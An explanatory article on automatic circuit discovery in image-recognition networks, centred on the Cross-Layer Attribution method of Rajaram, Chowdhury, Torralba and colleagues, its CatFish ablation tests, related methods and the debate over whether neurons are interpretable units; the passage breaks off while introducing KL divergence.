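# Antonio Torralba and the automatic discovery of visual circuits in vision models

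## From single neurons to circuits in vision networks

Antonio Torralba is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on computer vision. Since 2014, he and his collaborators have published a series of studies on the inner workings of neural networks that recognize images. One of these, *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), presents a method that takes a few example images of something, such as cars, and finds the circuit, or group of connected neurons, that a network uses to detect it. The earlier studies mostly examined neurons one at a time, which revealed a good deal but also raised questions that studying single neurons can't answer.

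### Layers, neurons and gradients

An image network computes its answer in stages called layers. The first layer works on the pixels, each later layer works on the output of the layer before it, and the last one gives a score to every label on a fixed list ("minivan", "tabby"). In a convolutional network, the kind behind nearly all the results below, a layer has a few dozen to a few thousand small filters. Each filter slides over the whole picture and produces a number, called an activation, at every position. The activation is high where the pattern the filter responds to is present and low or zero elsewhere. Researchers usually treat one such filter, or channel, as one neuron or "unit", though *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) extends "unit" to any single number that can be computed from the input.

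A neuron's activation is computed by multiplying the activations of neurons in the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adding up the results and replacing any negative total with zero. An earlier neuron raises the later one's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights by going through many labeled pictures and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that makes the right label score higher. The training algorithm finds that direction by computing gradients. A gradient is the rate at which one number in the calculation changes when another changes a little. If raising neuron A's activation by 0.1 raises neuron B's by 0.3, the gradient of B with respect to A is 3. Unlike a weight, a gradient can differ from picture to picture, because a neuron stuck at zero on some picture does not respond to small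 changes in its inputs.

### What single neurons detect

Training labels specify only what a network's last layer should produce, so researchers have to examine the neurons in earlier layers to find out what they detect. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two networks of the same design. One had learned to recognize 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals, from 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. The other had learned to recognize 205 kinds of place, such as bedroom or art gallery, from 2.4 million pictures with no labels for the objects in them. For each neuron, the researchers gathered the pictures that activated it most, then covered small patches of each picture, at about 5,000 positions, to see which parts the neuron responded to. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at the top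 60 images for each neuron, named the common theme and marked any images that didn't fit.

Many neurons in the place network detected objects. Of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional stage, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, each a different kind, while 115 detected no object. The number of neurons per object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue for telling places apart (0.84) than with how common it was in the pictures (0.54). This suggests, but does not prove, that the detectors help the network recognize places and don't merely reflect which objects are common in the photographs.

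Human judges are slow, and one group's wording is hard to compare with another's. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced them with a dataset. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, whose labels mark objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, most of them pixel by pixel. To score a neuron, they ran all the pictures through the network, recorded the neuron's activation at every position and picked the threshold that only the top 0.5% of values exceed. They then enlarged each activation map to the size of the picture and kept the regions above the threshold. Call these regions *M* and the regions labeled with some concept *L*. The score, "intersection over union", compares the two across the dataset:

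$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

Suppose a neuron's regions cover 100 pixels, the dogs cover 300, and 50 pixels lie in both. The union is 350 pixels, so the score for "dog" is 50/350, or 0.14. A neuron's label is its highest-scoring concept, and the neuron counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low partly because the neuron's regions can cover only about one position in 200, so they can never fill a concept that takes up much of the picture. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed how many neurons qualified but not how the networks ranked.

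A bigger worry is that a neuron scores badly if it detects something absent from Broden's list of concepts, however reliably it does so. When human raters checked the labels for one network, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones in the highest convolutional layer. In the lowest layer, where Broden's colors and textures describe only a minority of the neurons well, they accepted 37% and 82%.

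The same study also tested whether it makes sense to examine single neurons. The researchers used a rotation to replace a layer's 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them. This loses no information, and a matching correction in the next layer would leave the network's answers unchanged. The mixtures matched 80% fewer concepts than the original neurons did. If concepts lay equally in every direction, the two sets should have matched about the same number, so individual neurons do have a special status, at least in the network the researchers tested.

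None of this shows that the network relies on these neurons. Earlier work had found that removing neurons selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which Torralba co-wrote, re-examined that finding. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues then measured the effect on each class. They ablated chosen neurons, forcing their output to zero, in a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. For "ski resort", the four neurons that mattered most, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer, detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%), and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. Accuracy over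 all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, which helps explain why the effect had not shown up in overall accuracy.

Bau and colleagues did something similar with a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 tree neurons removed more than half of the tree pixels, and walls appeared where the trees had stood. Switching on 20 door neurons added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or sky. Since the same 20 neurons had different effects in different places, their effects depended on the rest of the network as well as on the neurons themselves.

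### What one neuron cannot show

These experiments link neurons to the picture and to the network's final answer, but not to other neurons. All the ski-resort neurons are in one layer, and removing them does not show which earlier neurons the snow detector depends on.

Rajaram and colleagues name two questions of this kind: whether a network uses one feature to compute another, and whether two features share a backbone. A wheel neuron and a car neuron may respond to the same photographs because the car neuron takes input from the wheel neuron, or only because cars have wheels. The difference matters when repairing a network. Rajaram and colleagues cite a classifier that labeled skin lesions malignant when a ruler was in the picture, and another that mistook huskies for wolves because of the snow. Finding a neuron that detects rulers helps, but repairing the first classifier depends on knowing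 how that neuron affects the diagnosis.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, had traced such a route by hand in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They treated the network as a graph, with neurons as the nodes and weights as the connections, and a circuit as a piece of that graph. They first worked out what individual neurons detect, partly by feature visualization, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. One neuron in mixed4c, a mid-to-late layer, detects cars. They then went back one layer, to mixed4b, to see which neurons feed it. According to Rajaram and colleagues, the three with the largest weights into the car neuron detect wheels, windows and car bodies.

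The weights also encode position. A convolutional connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Here the grids show that windows excite the car neuron when they are at the top of its field of view, and wheels excite it when they are at the bottom, which amounts to a simple algorithm for finding a car. This explanation is falsifiable, because, as Olah and colleagues point out, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how changing its weights would affect its behavior.

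In the next layer, Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than held in another dedicated car neuron. They call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, since the network can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same image. Superposition produces neurons with several unrelated meanings, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations, which makes it hard to interpret.

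Two other difficulties would remain even if every neuron had one meaning. First, Olah and colleagues describe spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, which nobody can repeat for every concept in every model. Second, a weight is the same for all pictures, so a large weight into the car neuron doesn't show that a neuron helps detect cars. The neuron contributes nothing to detecting a car if it never activates on pictures of cars.

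### Automating the search

Rajaram and colleagues drew on work with language models, where automated searches had already reproduced circuits that people had found by hand. The nodes in those circuits are usually larger than single neurons. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which the nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and processing blocks called MLPs. A connection, or edge, runs from each node to every later node that takes in its output. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the edges and discards those whose removal hardly changes the model's output. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using a task in which the model has to produce a number larger than another number in the text. ACDC kept 68 of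 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. This is good evidence that the edges ACDC keeps belong to the circuit, but weaker evidence that it finds every edge in the circuit.

Other methods followed quickly. Course notes by Atkinson and Prakash (2024), *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe a faster alternative called attribution patching, and by July 2026 *CircuitKIT* (2026) offered thirteen discovery algorithms in one software library. In vision, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) credits Hamblin and colleagues with automating circuit discovery in 2022 by pruning away parts of the network. Automation was therefore not new, and the MIT paper's contribution lies in how it specifies and traces a circuit.

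### The authors and their reasons

Achyuta Rajaram and Neil Chowdhury contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Torralba, Jacob Andreas and Sarah Schwettmann. All five worked at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), Rajaram while still at Phillips Exeter Academy, a high school in New Hampshire. They presented a first version at a workshop of the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and posted the current one on the preprint server arXiv in April 2024. The workshop abstract refers to the subgraph behind a "capability", while the later abstract refers to the subgraph behind the recognition of a visual concept, which is closer to what the experiments test. Rajaram won first place and $250,000 at the 2024 Regeneron Science Talent Search, a competition for American high-school seniors, with a project that had the same title as the paper, according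 to Society for Science's *2024 Regeneron Science Talent Search Media Kit* (2024).

Torralba's own reasons for looking inside networks appear mostly in papers he wrote with others. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues thought that progress in computer vision would depend partly on understanding what the inner layers learn. Torralba took a similar view in a 2017 talk at Google's PAIR Symposium, recorded in Joho the Blog's live notes, *Antonio Torralba on machine vision, human vision* (2017). According to the notes, which the blogger warns may paraphrase him badly, he concluded that networks build representations that people can sometimes interpret, that these may solve a more interesting task than the one they were trained on, and that understanding how they arise might lead to new ways of training without labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) adds the aim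 of making AI systems more explainable. By 2020, Bau and colleagues were arguing that accuracy alone does not reveal how a network solves its task, since networks that perform well can differ in their sensitivity to shape and texture.

After the workshop version, four of the five authors moved on to automating interpretability experiments. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), including Rajaram, Andreas and Torralba, equipped a model that handles both images and text with tools for running experiments on other models. The group's earlier labeling tool, MILAN, made one-shot guesses about what a neuron detects, which were often imprecise according to the new agent's project page, whereas the new agent, MAIA, tests its guesses. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a neuron for which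 the pictures that activated it most showed people in formal dress. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties, then added a bow tie to a picture of a face and found that the activation rose. Its descriptions were often as good as those of human experts, but it sometimes wrongly confirmed its first guess or drew conclusions from very little evidence. In the same article, Schwettmann calls locating behaviors inside large systems a key part of auditing them for safety. By describing neurons one by one, MAIA returned to the job that Mechanical Turk workers did in 2014.

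### What counts as a circuit

Rajaram and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a trained network that uses features of the input to build an intermediate representation, which later affects the output. Some work on language models uses a stricter definition, in which the subgraph must also account for most of some observable behavior in the output. Rajaram and colleagues chose the looser definition deliberately. ImageNet has labels for cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars but none for cars in general, so InceptionV1 has no single "car" score that a method like ACDC could use to decide which edges to remove. The researchers also wanted their method to work on CLIP, a model that labels a picture by finding the nearest piece of text and so has no fixed list of labels. They use the method on CLIP to counter misleading writing in images.

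They therefore let the user specify the concept with example pictures, and their algorithm, Cross-Layer Attribution, traces which neurons influence which from one layer to the next on those pictures. A circuit for an intermediate concept has no output of its own, so researchers can't run it alone and check whether a behavior survives, as they can under the stricter definition, which requires a circuit to account for a behavior. Most of the evidence for the circuit has to come from removing it and seeing what the network can no longer do.

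## How the method finds the circuit for a concept

The user of Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA) chooses the example pictures, the layers to search, and the number of neurons, k, that the circuit will have in each layer. CLA first scores the influence between every pair of neurons in successive layers, then looks for k neurons in each layer with high scores between them.

### Scoring the connections

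Take a neuron m in one layer and a neuron n in the next. On each picture, Rajaram and colleagues reduce n's activation map to a single number, the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared activations). They compute the gradient of this norm with respect to m's activation, multiply it by the size of m's activation, and average the result over the set of example pictures, X:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,n)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}|a_m(x)|\cdot\frac{\partial\lVert a_n(x)\rVert_2}{\partial a_m(x)}$$

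Neuron m has a map too, so the method multiplies m's activation by the gradient at each position and adds the products to get one score for the pair. If m is active at only one position in a picture, with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.5, the score is 1. This is roughly how much n's norm would fall if m's activation dropped to zero. The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and switching a neuron off can be a large change.

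Both factors are needed because each excludes neurons that the other would include. A neuron that responds strongly to cars (activation 4) but hardly affects the next layer (gradient 0.01) scores only 0.04. So does a neuron that could strongly affect the next layer (gradient 2) but barely responds to cars (activation 0.02). A search for the most active neurons would find the first, and a search for the largest weights could find the second.

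The formula takes the absolute value of the activation but not of the gradient. A neuron that lowers n's response therefore gets a negative score, and CLA will not select it unless it runs out of higher-scoring candidates. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) ask how a network might build a banana detector that does not respond to duck bills, and point out that a feature is useful only if it responds to some things and not to others. A neuron that suppresses the banana detector whenever a duck bill appears would be an important part of the mechanism, but CLA would miss it. Ignoring the sign of the gradient would not help much, because such a neuron would rarely be active on pictures of bananas and would still score close to zero.

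### Choosing the neurons

CLA starts with a guess at the circuit, built one layer at a time. In the first layer, it keeps the k neurons with the highest total score to all neurons in the next layer. In the second layer, it keeps the k neurons with the highest total score from the neurons it just chose, and it repeats this step through the last layer.

The first layer's neurons may feed mostly into neurons outside the circuit, so CLA then revises its selection. It sweeps backward from the second-to-last layer to the first, choosing each layer's neurons again by their total score into the circuit's neurons in the layer after it. It then sweeps forward from the second layer onward, choosing each layer's neurons by the total score they receive from the circuit's neurons in the layer before it. It repeats the two sweeps until the circuit stops changing.

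A made-up example with three layers and k = 1 shows what the sweeps achieve. Each number is the score from the neuron in its row to the neuron in its column.

| Layer 1 to 2 | n1 | n2 | n3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| m2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| m3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

| Layer 2 to 3 | p1 | p2 | p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| n2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| n3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

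In the first layer, m1 has the highest total (1.5, against 1.2 for m2 and 0.3 for m3). Its strongest connection is to n1, and n1's strongest is to p2, so the first guess is m1–n1–p2, with a score of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. On the backward sweep, CLA picks n2, which has the highest score into p2 (0.3), and then m2, which has the highest score into n2 (1.2). The forward sweep keeps n2 but replaces p2 with p1, because n2 influences p1 more (0.9). The circuit is now m2–n2–p1, with a score of 2.1, and another pass doesn't change it.

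If the score from n2 to p2 is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the first guess is the same, but on the backward sweep n1 has the highest score into p2, so CLA keeps n1 and then m1. It stops at a circuit that scores 0.8, although the circuit that scores 2.1 still exists. The search is therefore not guaranteed to find the best circuit. It also could not check every possibility, because there are nearly 290 billion ways to pick 5 neurons from a single layer of 512.

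It also follows from the published pseudocode that the search need not stop at all. Here is another made-up example with k = 1:

| Layer 1 to 2 | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| m2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

| Layer 2 to 3 | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | 2 | 0 |
| n2 | 0 | 1 |
| n3 | 0 | 2 |
| n4 | 1 | 0 |

If the search starts from m1, CLA goes forward to n2 and then p2. Going backward from p2, it picks n3 and then m2. Going forward from m2, it picks n4 and then p1. The next pass goes back through n1 to m1 and forward again to n2 and p2. The circuit therefore alternates between m1–n2–p2 and m2–n4–p1. The pseudocode ends the search only when a pass leaves the circuit unchanged, so this search never ends.

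This happens because each choice depends on only one neighboring layer. Going backward, CLA picks n3 for its influence on p2, and going forward it drops n3 because m2 has a stronger connection to n4. In their prose, Rajaram and colleagues describe choosing neurons by their scores with both neighboring layers, which would be safer. No step could then lower the total score, so the search would have to settle, provided it kept the current neurons in a tie. It would stop immediately at m1–n2–p2 in this example, but it would still get stuck at 0.8 in the earlier one. A limit on the number of passes would also end the loop, but the circuit would then depend on whether the limit was odd or even.

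### The car circuit

Rajaram and colleagues first tried CLA on the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1. They used 100 pictures, 25 each from ImageNet's classes for cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and searched layers 4b, 4c and 4d with k = 5. CLA recovered all four neurons of the original circuit, three in 4b and one in 4c. According to Rajaram and colleagues, the other 11 neurons it selected also detect car features.

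This is encouraging, because CLA started from pictures of cars and did not need anyone to identify a car neuron first. But the two searches are not fully independent, since gradients depend on the same weights that Olah and colleagues followed by hand. The result is also better evidence of what CLA finds than of what it wrongly includes. Olah and colleagues picked out only the three largest weights into one neuron, so a neuron missing from their circuit may still belong in it, and their work can't show whether the other 11 neurons CLA returned are correct. With k = 5, CLA returns 15 neurons from three layers whether the network uses six or sixty neurons to detect cars.

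A circuit would be hard to trust if it changed completely with the choice of k, so Rajaram and colleagues ran the search from scratch at many values of k and compared each circuit with the next larger one. The overlap between the two sets of neurons, measured as intersection over union, never fell below 0.85.

If a circuit with 55 neurons per layer contained all of a circuit with 50, their overlap would be 50/55, or 0.91. An overlap of 0.85 means that about 48 of the 50 neurons remain. So the search does not seem to jump between unrelated circuits as k grows, which was a real risk because it can get stuck. Small changes could still add up between, say, k = 5 and k = 50. Stability also doesn't show that the circuits are right, since ranking neurons by a fixed score, even a useless one, would give perfectly nested circuits. The removal tests bear on the separate question of how much the circuit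 depends on the choice of example pictures.

### One circuit or several

Rajaram and colleagues say CLA's main limitation is that it uses a fixed number of neurons per layer. The pseudocode accepts a different number, k, for each layer, but the user has to choose these numbers, usually without knowing how many neurons the concept needs. CLA also returns a single circuit for each set of pictures. It averages scores over the pictures, so a connection that matters in only a tenth of them counts at a tenth of its strength, and everything the pictures have in common ends up in the same circuit.

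Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, made the opposite choices. Their method can start from a single picture. It finds the neurons whose activation on that picture is in the top 1% of their activations across the whole dataset, and grows a separate circuit from each of them. To extend a circuit, it sets a neuron to zero, runs the next layer again and records how much each neuron there drops. A neuron joins the circuit if it passes two tests:

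- Its share of the total drop is unusually large. A statistical method for identifying extreme values sets the threshold.
- It responds to many of the same pictures as the neuron before it. If 6 of the earlier neuron's 10 top pictures are also among the later neuron's top pictures, the score is 0.6, and it has to be above the layer's average.

The circuit grows until no more neurons pass, so its size can vary with the concept. For a picture of a scoreboard, the method returned 17 circuits, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock.

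The separation is useful when a picture contains several things. In one case, the image classifier ResNet-50 labeled a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues found one circuit related to soccer balls and another related to the dog. Switching off the soccer ball circuit or amplifying the dog circuit raised the score for the correct label. CLA would have returned a single circuit that mixed the dog and the ball, unless the user had supplied separate examples of each.

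To check that the circuits mattered, Kwon and colleagues removed them from ResNet-50 for 100 randomly chosen pictures. The average output score fell from 17.17 to 6.41, but only to 15.66 when they removed the same number of neurons at random. They also compared their method with CLA by deleting connections in the last block of ResNet-50, strongest first, and then by adding them in the same order. A steeper curve means that a method is better at ranking the most important connections highest. CLA's curves were slightly steeper, though Kwon and colleagues add that their own circuits led to a larger drop in the deletion test. The comparison covers only one block of one network, but it suggests that CLA's scores rank connections at least as well as theirs.

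Kwon and colleagues also describe CLA as limited to concepts tied to class labels, which seems too strong. CLA's formula contains no class scores, and the car run targeted a category that ImageNet has no label for. Their own method still needs thresholds, although loosening the first one from the 95th percentile to the 60th made little difference to how much the output fell. They note that strict thresholds may split one concept across several circuits. Their method also leaves out inhibition, as CLA does, because it counts drops and treats any rise as zero.

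### Neurons that serve several concepts

Both methods build circuits out of neurons, which assumes that neurons are suitable units. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) found neurons in ResNet-50 that respond to unrelated concepts, including one whose most activating pictures show lipstick and boars. To separate the concepts, they took the 100 pictures that activated a neuron most and, for each picture, multiplied activation by gradient to score how much each neuron in the layer below contributed. They then split the pictures into two groups by these scores. If lipstick and boars activate the neuron through different neurons in the layer below, their pictures fall into different groups, and each group defines a "virtual neuron" with a single meaning.

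This is almost the same score CLA uses, except that Dreyer and colleagues keep the pictures separate, while CLA averages them. The pictures within their groups resembled one another more than pictures grouped by activations alone. However, Dreyer and colleagues measured resemblance with CLIP, and they say the method still needs testing with human judges.

Such neurons are less of a problem for finding a circuit with CLA than for removing one. If all the example pictures show boars, the scores reflect only the path the network uses for boars, and the neuron's response to lipstick hardly affects them. But setting the neuron to zero removes both responses, so a researcher who removes the boar circuit may also damage the network's ability to recognize lipstick, and will not notice without checking.

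How common such neurons are is now in dispute. The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, in which Olah and colleagues described a neuron for cats and cars and a car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons. Nick Cammarata, one of those colleagues and now at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that they had misread both. He explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read back out, but he now finds that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no second published circuit of that kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

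The car run partly fits this view. Rajaram and colleagues found car-detecting neurons in layer 4d, where the representation of the car was supposed to have been spread across dog neurons. However, they identified these neurons from the pictures that activate each one most, which would not reveal a weaker response to something else.

Cammarata reports that he and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He blames design faults that made the later layers overflow, as well as weak tools for studying them. After he improved the design, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This is encouraging for anyone applying CLA to a newer network, but Rajaram and colleagues ran most of their tests on the last three layers of a retrained InceptionV1. They chose those layers because Network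 Dissection, the automatic labeling method, had found interpretable features there. That is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's description unless the retraining changed the layers or the two standards of "interpretable" differ.

The standard matters in language models too. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, but he says the figure depends on what counts as one thing. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Other critics listed by *Media Monitor* include Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who puts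 the share of the best models' inner workings that researchers understand at less than 0.01%. These objections are mostly to Cammarata's conclusions about large language models and do little to challenge his reading of the InceptionV1 circuits. Cammarata also concedes that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

In November 2026, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. "Sparse" means that a model needs only a few of its neurons at a time. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the sparsity figures come from a single model, and reports tests on 23 others. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), but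 a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. For a method like CLA, the number matters more than the share, because a circuit with twenty times as many neurons is harder to read even if each neuron is clear.

The answer may also depend on where in a network you look. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects language models to pack extra features into the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, but not into the neurons. ResNets carry a similar running total. If the same holds for them, the neuron for lipstick and boars may be better evidence about that total than about neurons in general.

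Researchers who doubt that neurons are the right units for a circuit can use others. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) describes circuits made of features from transcoders, which are separate models trained to imitate a layer using many features, only a few of them active at once. CLA could in principle use these features too, since it needs only activations and gradients. But the circuit would then run through an imitation of the network and would miss any behavior the transcoder failed to copy.

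## How a circuit is tested by removing it

If a group of neurons detects cars, a network without it should stop recognizing cars and otherwise work as before. This is hard to check in an ordinary image classifier, because nobody knows how much each label depends on a general car detector. Rajaram and colleagues therefore built a dataset, CatFish, in which every label is a pair of concepts, so they knew in advance which labels the network should predict less accurately when they removed the circuit for one concept.

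### Labels with known ingredients

CatFish uses photographs from ten ImageNet classes: tabby cat, tench (a fish), sports car, hot pot, shopping cart, petri dish, pajama, loafer, joystick and guillotine. The researchers made each picture by shrinking one photograph from each of two classes to 100 by 100 pixels and placing both, without overlap, on a plain background of 300 by 300 pixels. CatFish uses 20 of the 45 possible pairs of classes as its labels, among them "tabby-pajama" and "sportscar-loafer". There are 60,000 training pictures, 3,000 for each label, and the test pictures come from different photographs.

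The researchers then fine-tuned InceptionV1 on CatFish, continuing its training with the new pictures and labels. The resulting network has no label for a tabby alone. But it can hardly tell tabby-pajama from tabby-joystick and pajama-loafer without detecting the individual objects, so "tabby" should be an intermediate concept inside it. Removing the tabby circuit should disturb the four labels that contain a tabby and not affect the other 16.

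To find the tabby circuit, the researchers ran CLA on 25 pictures that each showed two tabbies, a pair that is not among the 20 labels. Pictures of tabbies with pajamas would have brought pajama neurons into the circuit too. The researchers found the circuits for the other nine concepts in the same way, always in the network's last three layers.

### Cutting the connections

The main intervention, edge pruning, takes four steps for each test picture:

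1. Run the network normally and save the activations in the circuit's first two layers. These are the "clean" activations.
2. Run it again, but set the circuit's neurons in the first of these layers to zero.
3. Compute the second layer from the altered first layer.
4. In the second layer, restore the clean activation of every neuron outside the circuit, then run the rest of the network.

Suppose a first-layer neuron feeds both a tabby neuron inside the circuit and a loafer neuron outside it. Setting the first-layer neuron to zero changes both, but step 4 restores the loafer neuron. This limits the damage to other concepts when a first-layer neuron contributes to several, though it doesn't help if the second-layer neuron does too.

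Edge pruning can also expose a circuit that is too small. Tabby neurons that CLA missed in the second layer keep their clean activations, and any it missed in the first layer still feed the second, so the network may still recognize tabbies. But edge pruning does not intervene on the circuit's neurons in the third layer, so once the first two layers are fixed, the choice of neurons in the third does not affect the result. A harsher intervention, circuit pruning, sets the circuit's neurons to zero in every layer, and the researchers used it on CLIP.

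### CLA against simpler choices

Rajaram and colleagues compared CLA with three other ways of choosing the same number of neurons: at random, by largest activation on the example pictures, and by largest weight. For each concept, they measured accuracy separately on labels that contain it and labels that don't, at many circuit sizes.

On labels containing the concept, cutting random neurons or those with the largest weights barely changed accuracy. Cutting the most active neurons clearly lowered accuracy, and cutting CLA's neurons lowered it much further. On the other labels, accuracy rose slightly after either of these last two cuts, because the network less often gave those pictures a label containing the removed concept. The paper presents these results only as curves, so the order of the methods is clear but the exact gaps are not.

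The random neurons are an important control, since removing any part of a network may do some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build such a control into their measure of necessity for language models:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy without random parts}-\text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact network}}$$

If a network scores 90% when intact, 88% with random neurons removed and 30% with the circuit removed, the circuit's necessity is (88 − 30)/90, or 0.64. In CatFish, removing random neurons had so little effect that nearly all of the damage from removing CLA's circuits would count toward necessity.

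The most active neurons are the tougher comparison. They overlapped little with the neurons CLA chose, so many neurons that respond strongly to a concept must have little effect on the network's answer. CLA had an advantage because its score estimates how much switching off a neuron affects the next layer, and switching off a neuron is close to what edge pruning does. But the score ignores the labels, so it did not guarantee an effect on the network's answers.

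The comparison with weights is less informative. The largest weights are the same for every concept, so one would not expect them to pick out tabbies without a known neuron to start from, such as the car neuron Olah and colleagues used.

### What complete removal looks like

It would be natural to expect accuracy on tabby pictures to fall to zero once the tabby is gone. It shouldn't, because the network can still recognize the other half of the picture and guess. Rajaram and colleagues list all 20 labels on their conference poster, which makes it possible to work out how often a guess would be right. Five labels contain a loafer, so a network that can no longer detect sports cars should label a sportscar-loafer picture correctly about one time in five. For the tabby, the figures are:

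| Picture | Labels containing the other object | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| tabby-petridish | 2 | 1/2 |
| tabby-pajama | 5 | 1/5 |
| tabby-joystick | 5 | 1/5 |
| tabby-hotpot | 4 | 1/4 |

The average is about 29%, and the same calculation gives between 22% and 28% for the other nine concepts. A curve that levels off in this range would therefore mean the removal had worked, not that some of the concept was left.

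This assumes that the network guesses evenly, but it might not. It could work by elimination. If a picture contains pajamas but no sign of a loafer, joystick, tench or shopping cart, the missing object must be a tabby. Accuracy would then stay high even after a perfect removal. Accuracy could also fall below 29%. The tabby neurons are close to zero in ordinary pictures without a tabby, so the network may have learned to treat zeros as evidence against a tabby.

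Rajaram and colleagues found that the network's predictions split roughly evenly, as the calculation assumes. After they cut the sports car circuit, the network no longer recognized the sports car in a sportscar-loafer picture but still recognized the loafer, and it was about equally likely to give the picture any of the loafer labels. This is stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy, which would also occur if the cut had disrupted the network in general.

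When the researchers removed larger and larger tabby circuits, the probability of the correct label fell gradually, so the tests do not show a natural size for the circuit.

### From ingredients to labels

To study how the network combines the ingredients, Rajaram and colleagues ran CLA again on 25 pictures from each label, such as tabby-pajama, with twice as many neurons per layer. They compared the resulting circuit with the tabby and pajama circuits put together. The overlap, measured as intersection over union, was high across the labels. The circuits for tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick shared five neurons over the three layers, and the pictures that most strongly activated each of these neurons showed tabbies.

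The researchers conclude that the network builds a circuit for each label directly out of the circuits for its ingredients. The overlap shows that the network uses many of the same neurons for a tabby whether the tabby is next to pajamas or another tabby, but it is weaker evidence about how the network combines the tabby and the pajamas. A picture with a tabby in one corner and pajamas in another will activate both sets of neurons, and CLA will tend to select both even if they don't interact until the final step that chooses a label.

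CatFish is also an easy case because its labels strongly encouraged the network to learn the ten ingredients, and earlier training on ImageNet had already taught it to tell those ten classes apart. The results show that CLA can find a hierarchy that training built into a network, but not that ordinary networks are organized as neatly.

For an ordinary InceptionV1, the researchers tested the car circuit by path patching. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, this means changing what one part of a network passes to one other part while leaving its effects on everything else alone. Rajaram and colleagues ran the network on pictures of sports cars but replaced the activations along every path in the circuit with those from a randomly chosen picture of a banana. They measured the effect on the output with the KL divergence, which compares two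 sets of probabilities, P and Q:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

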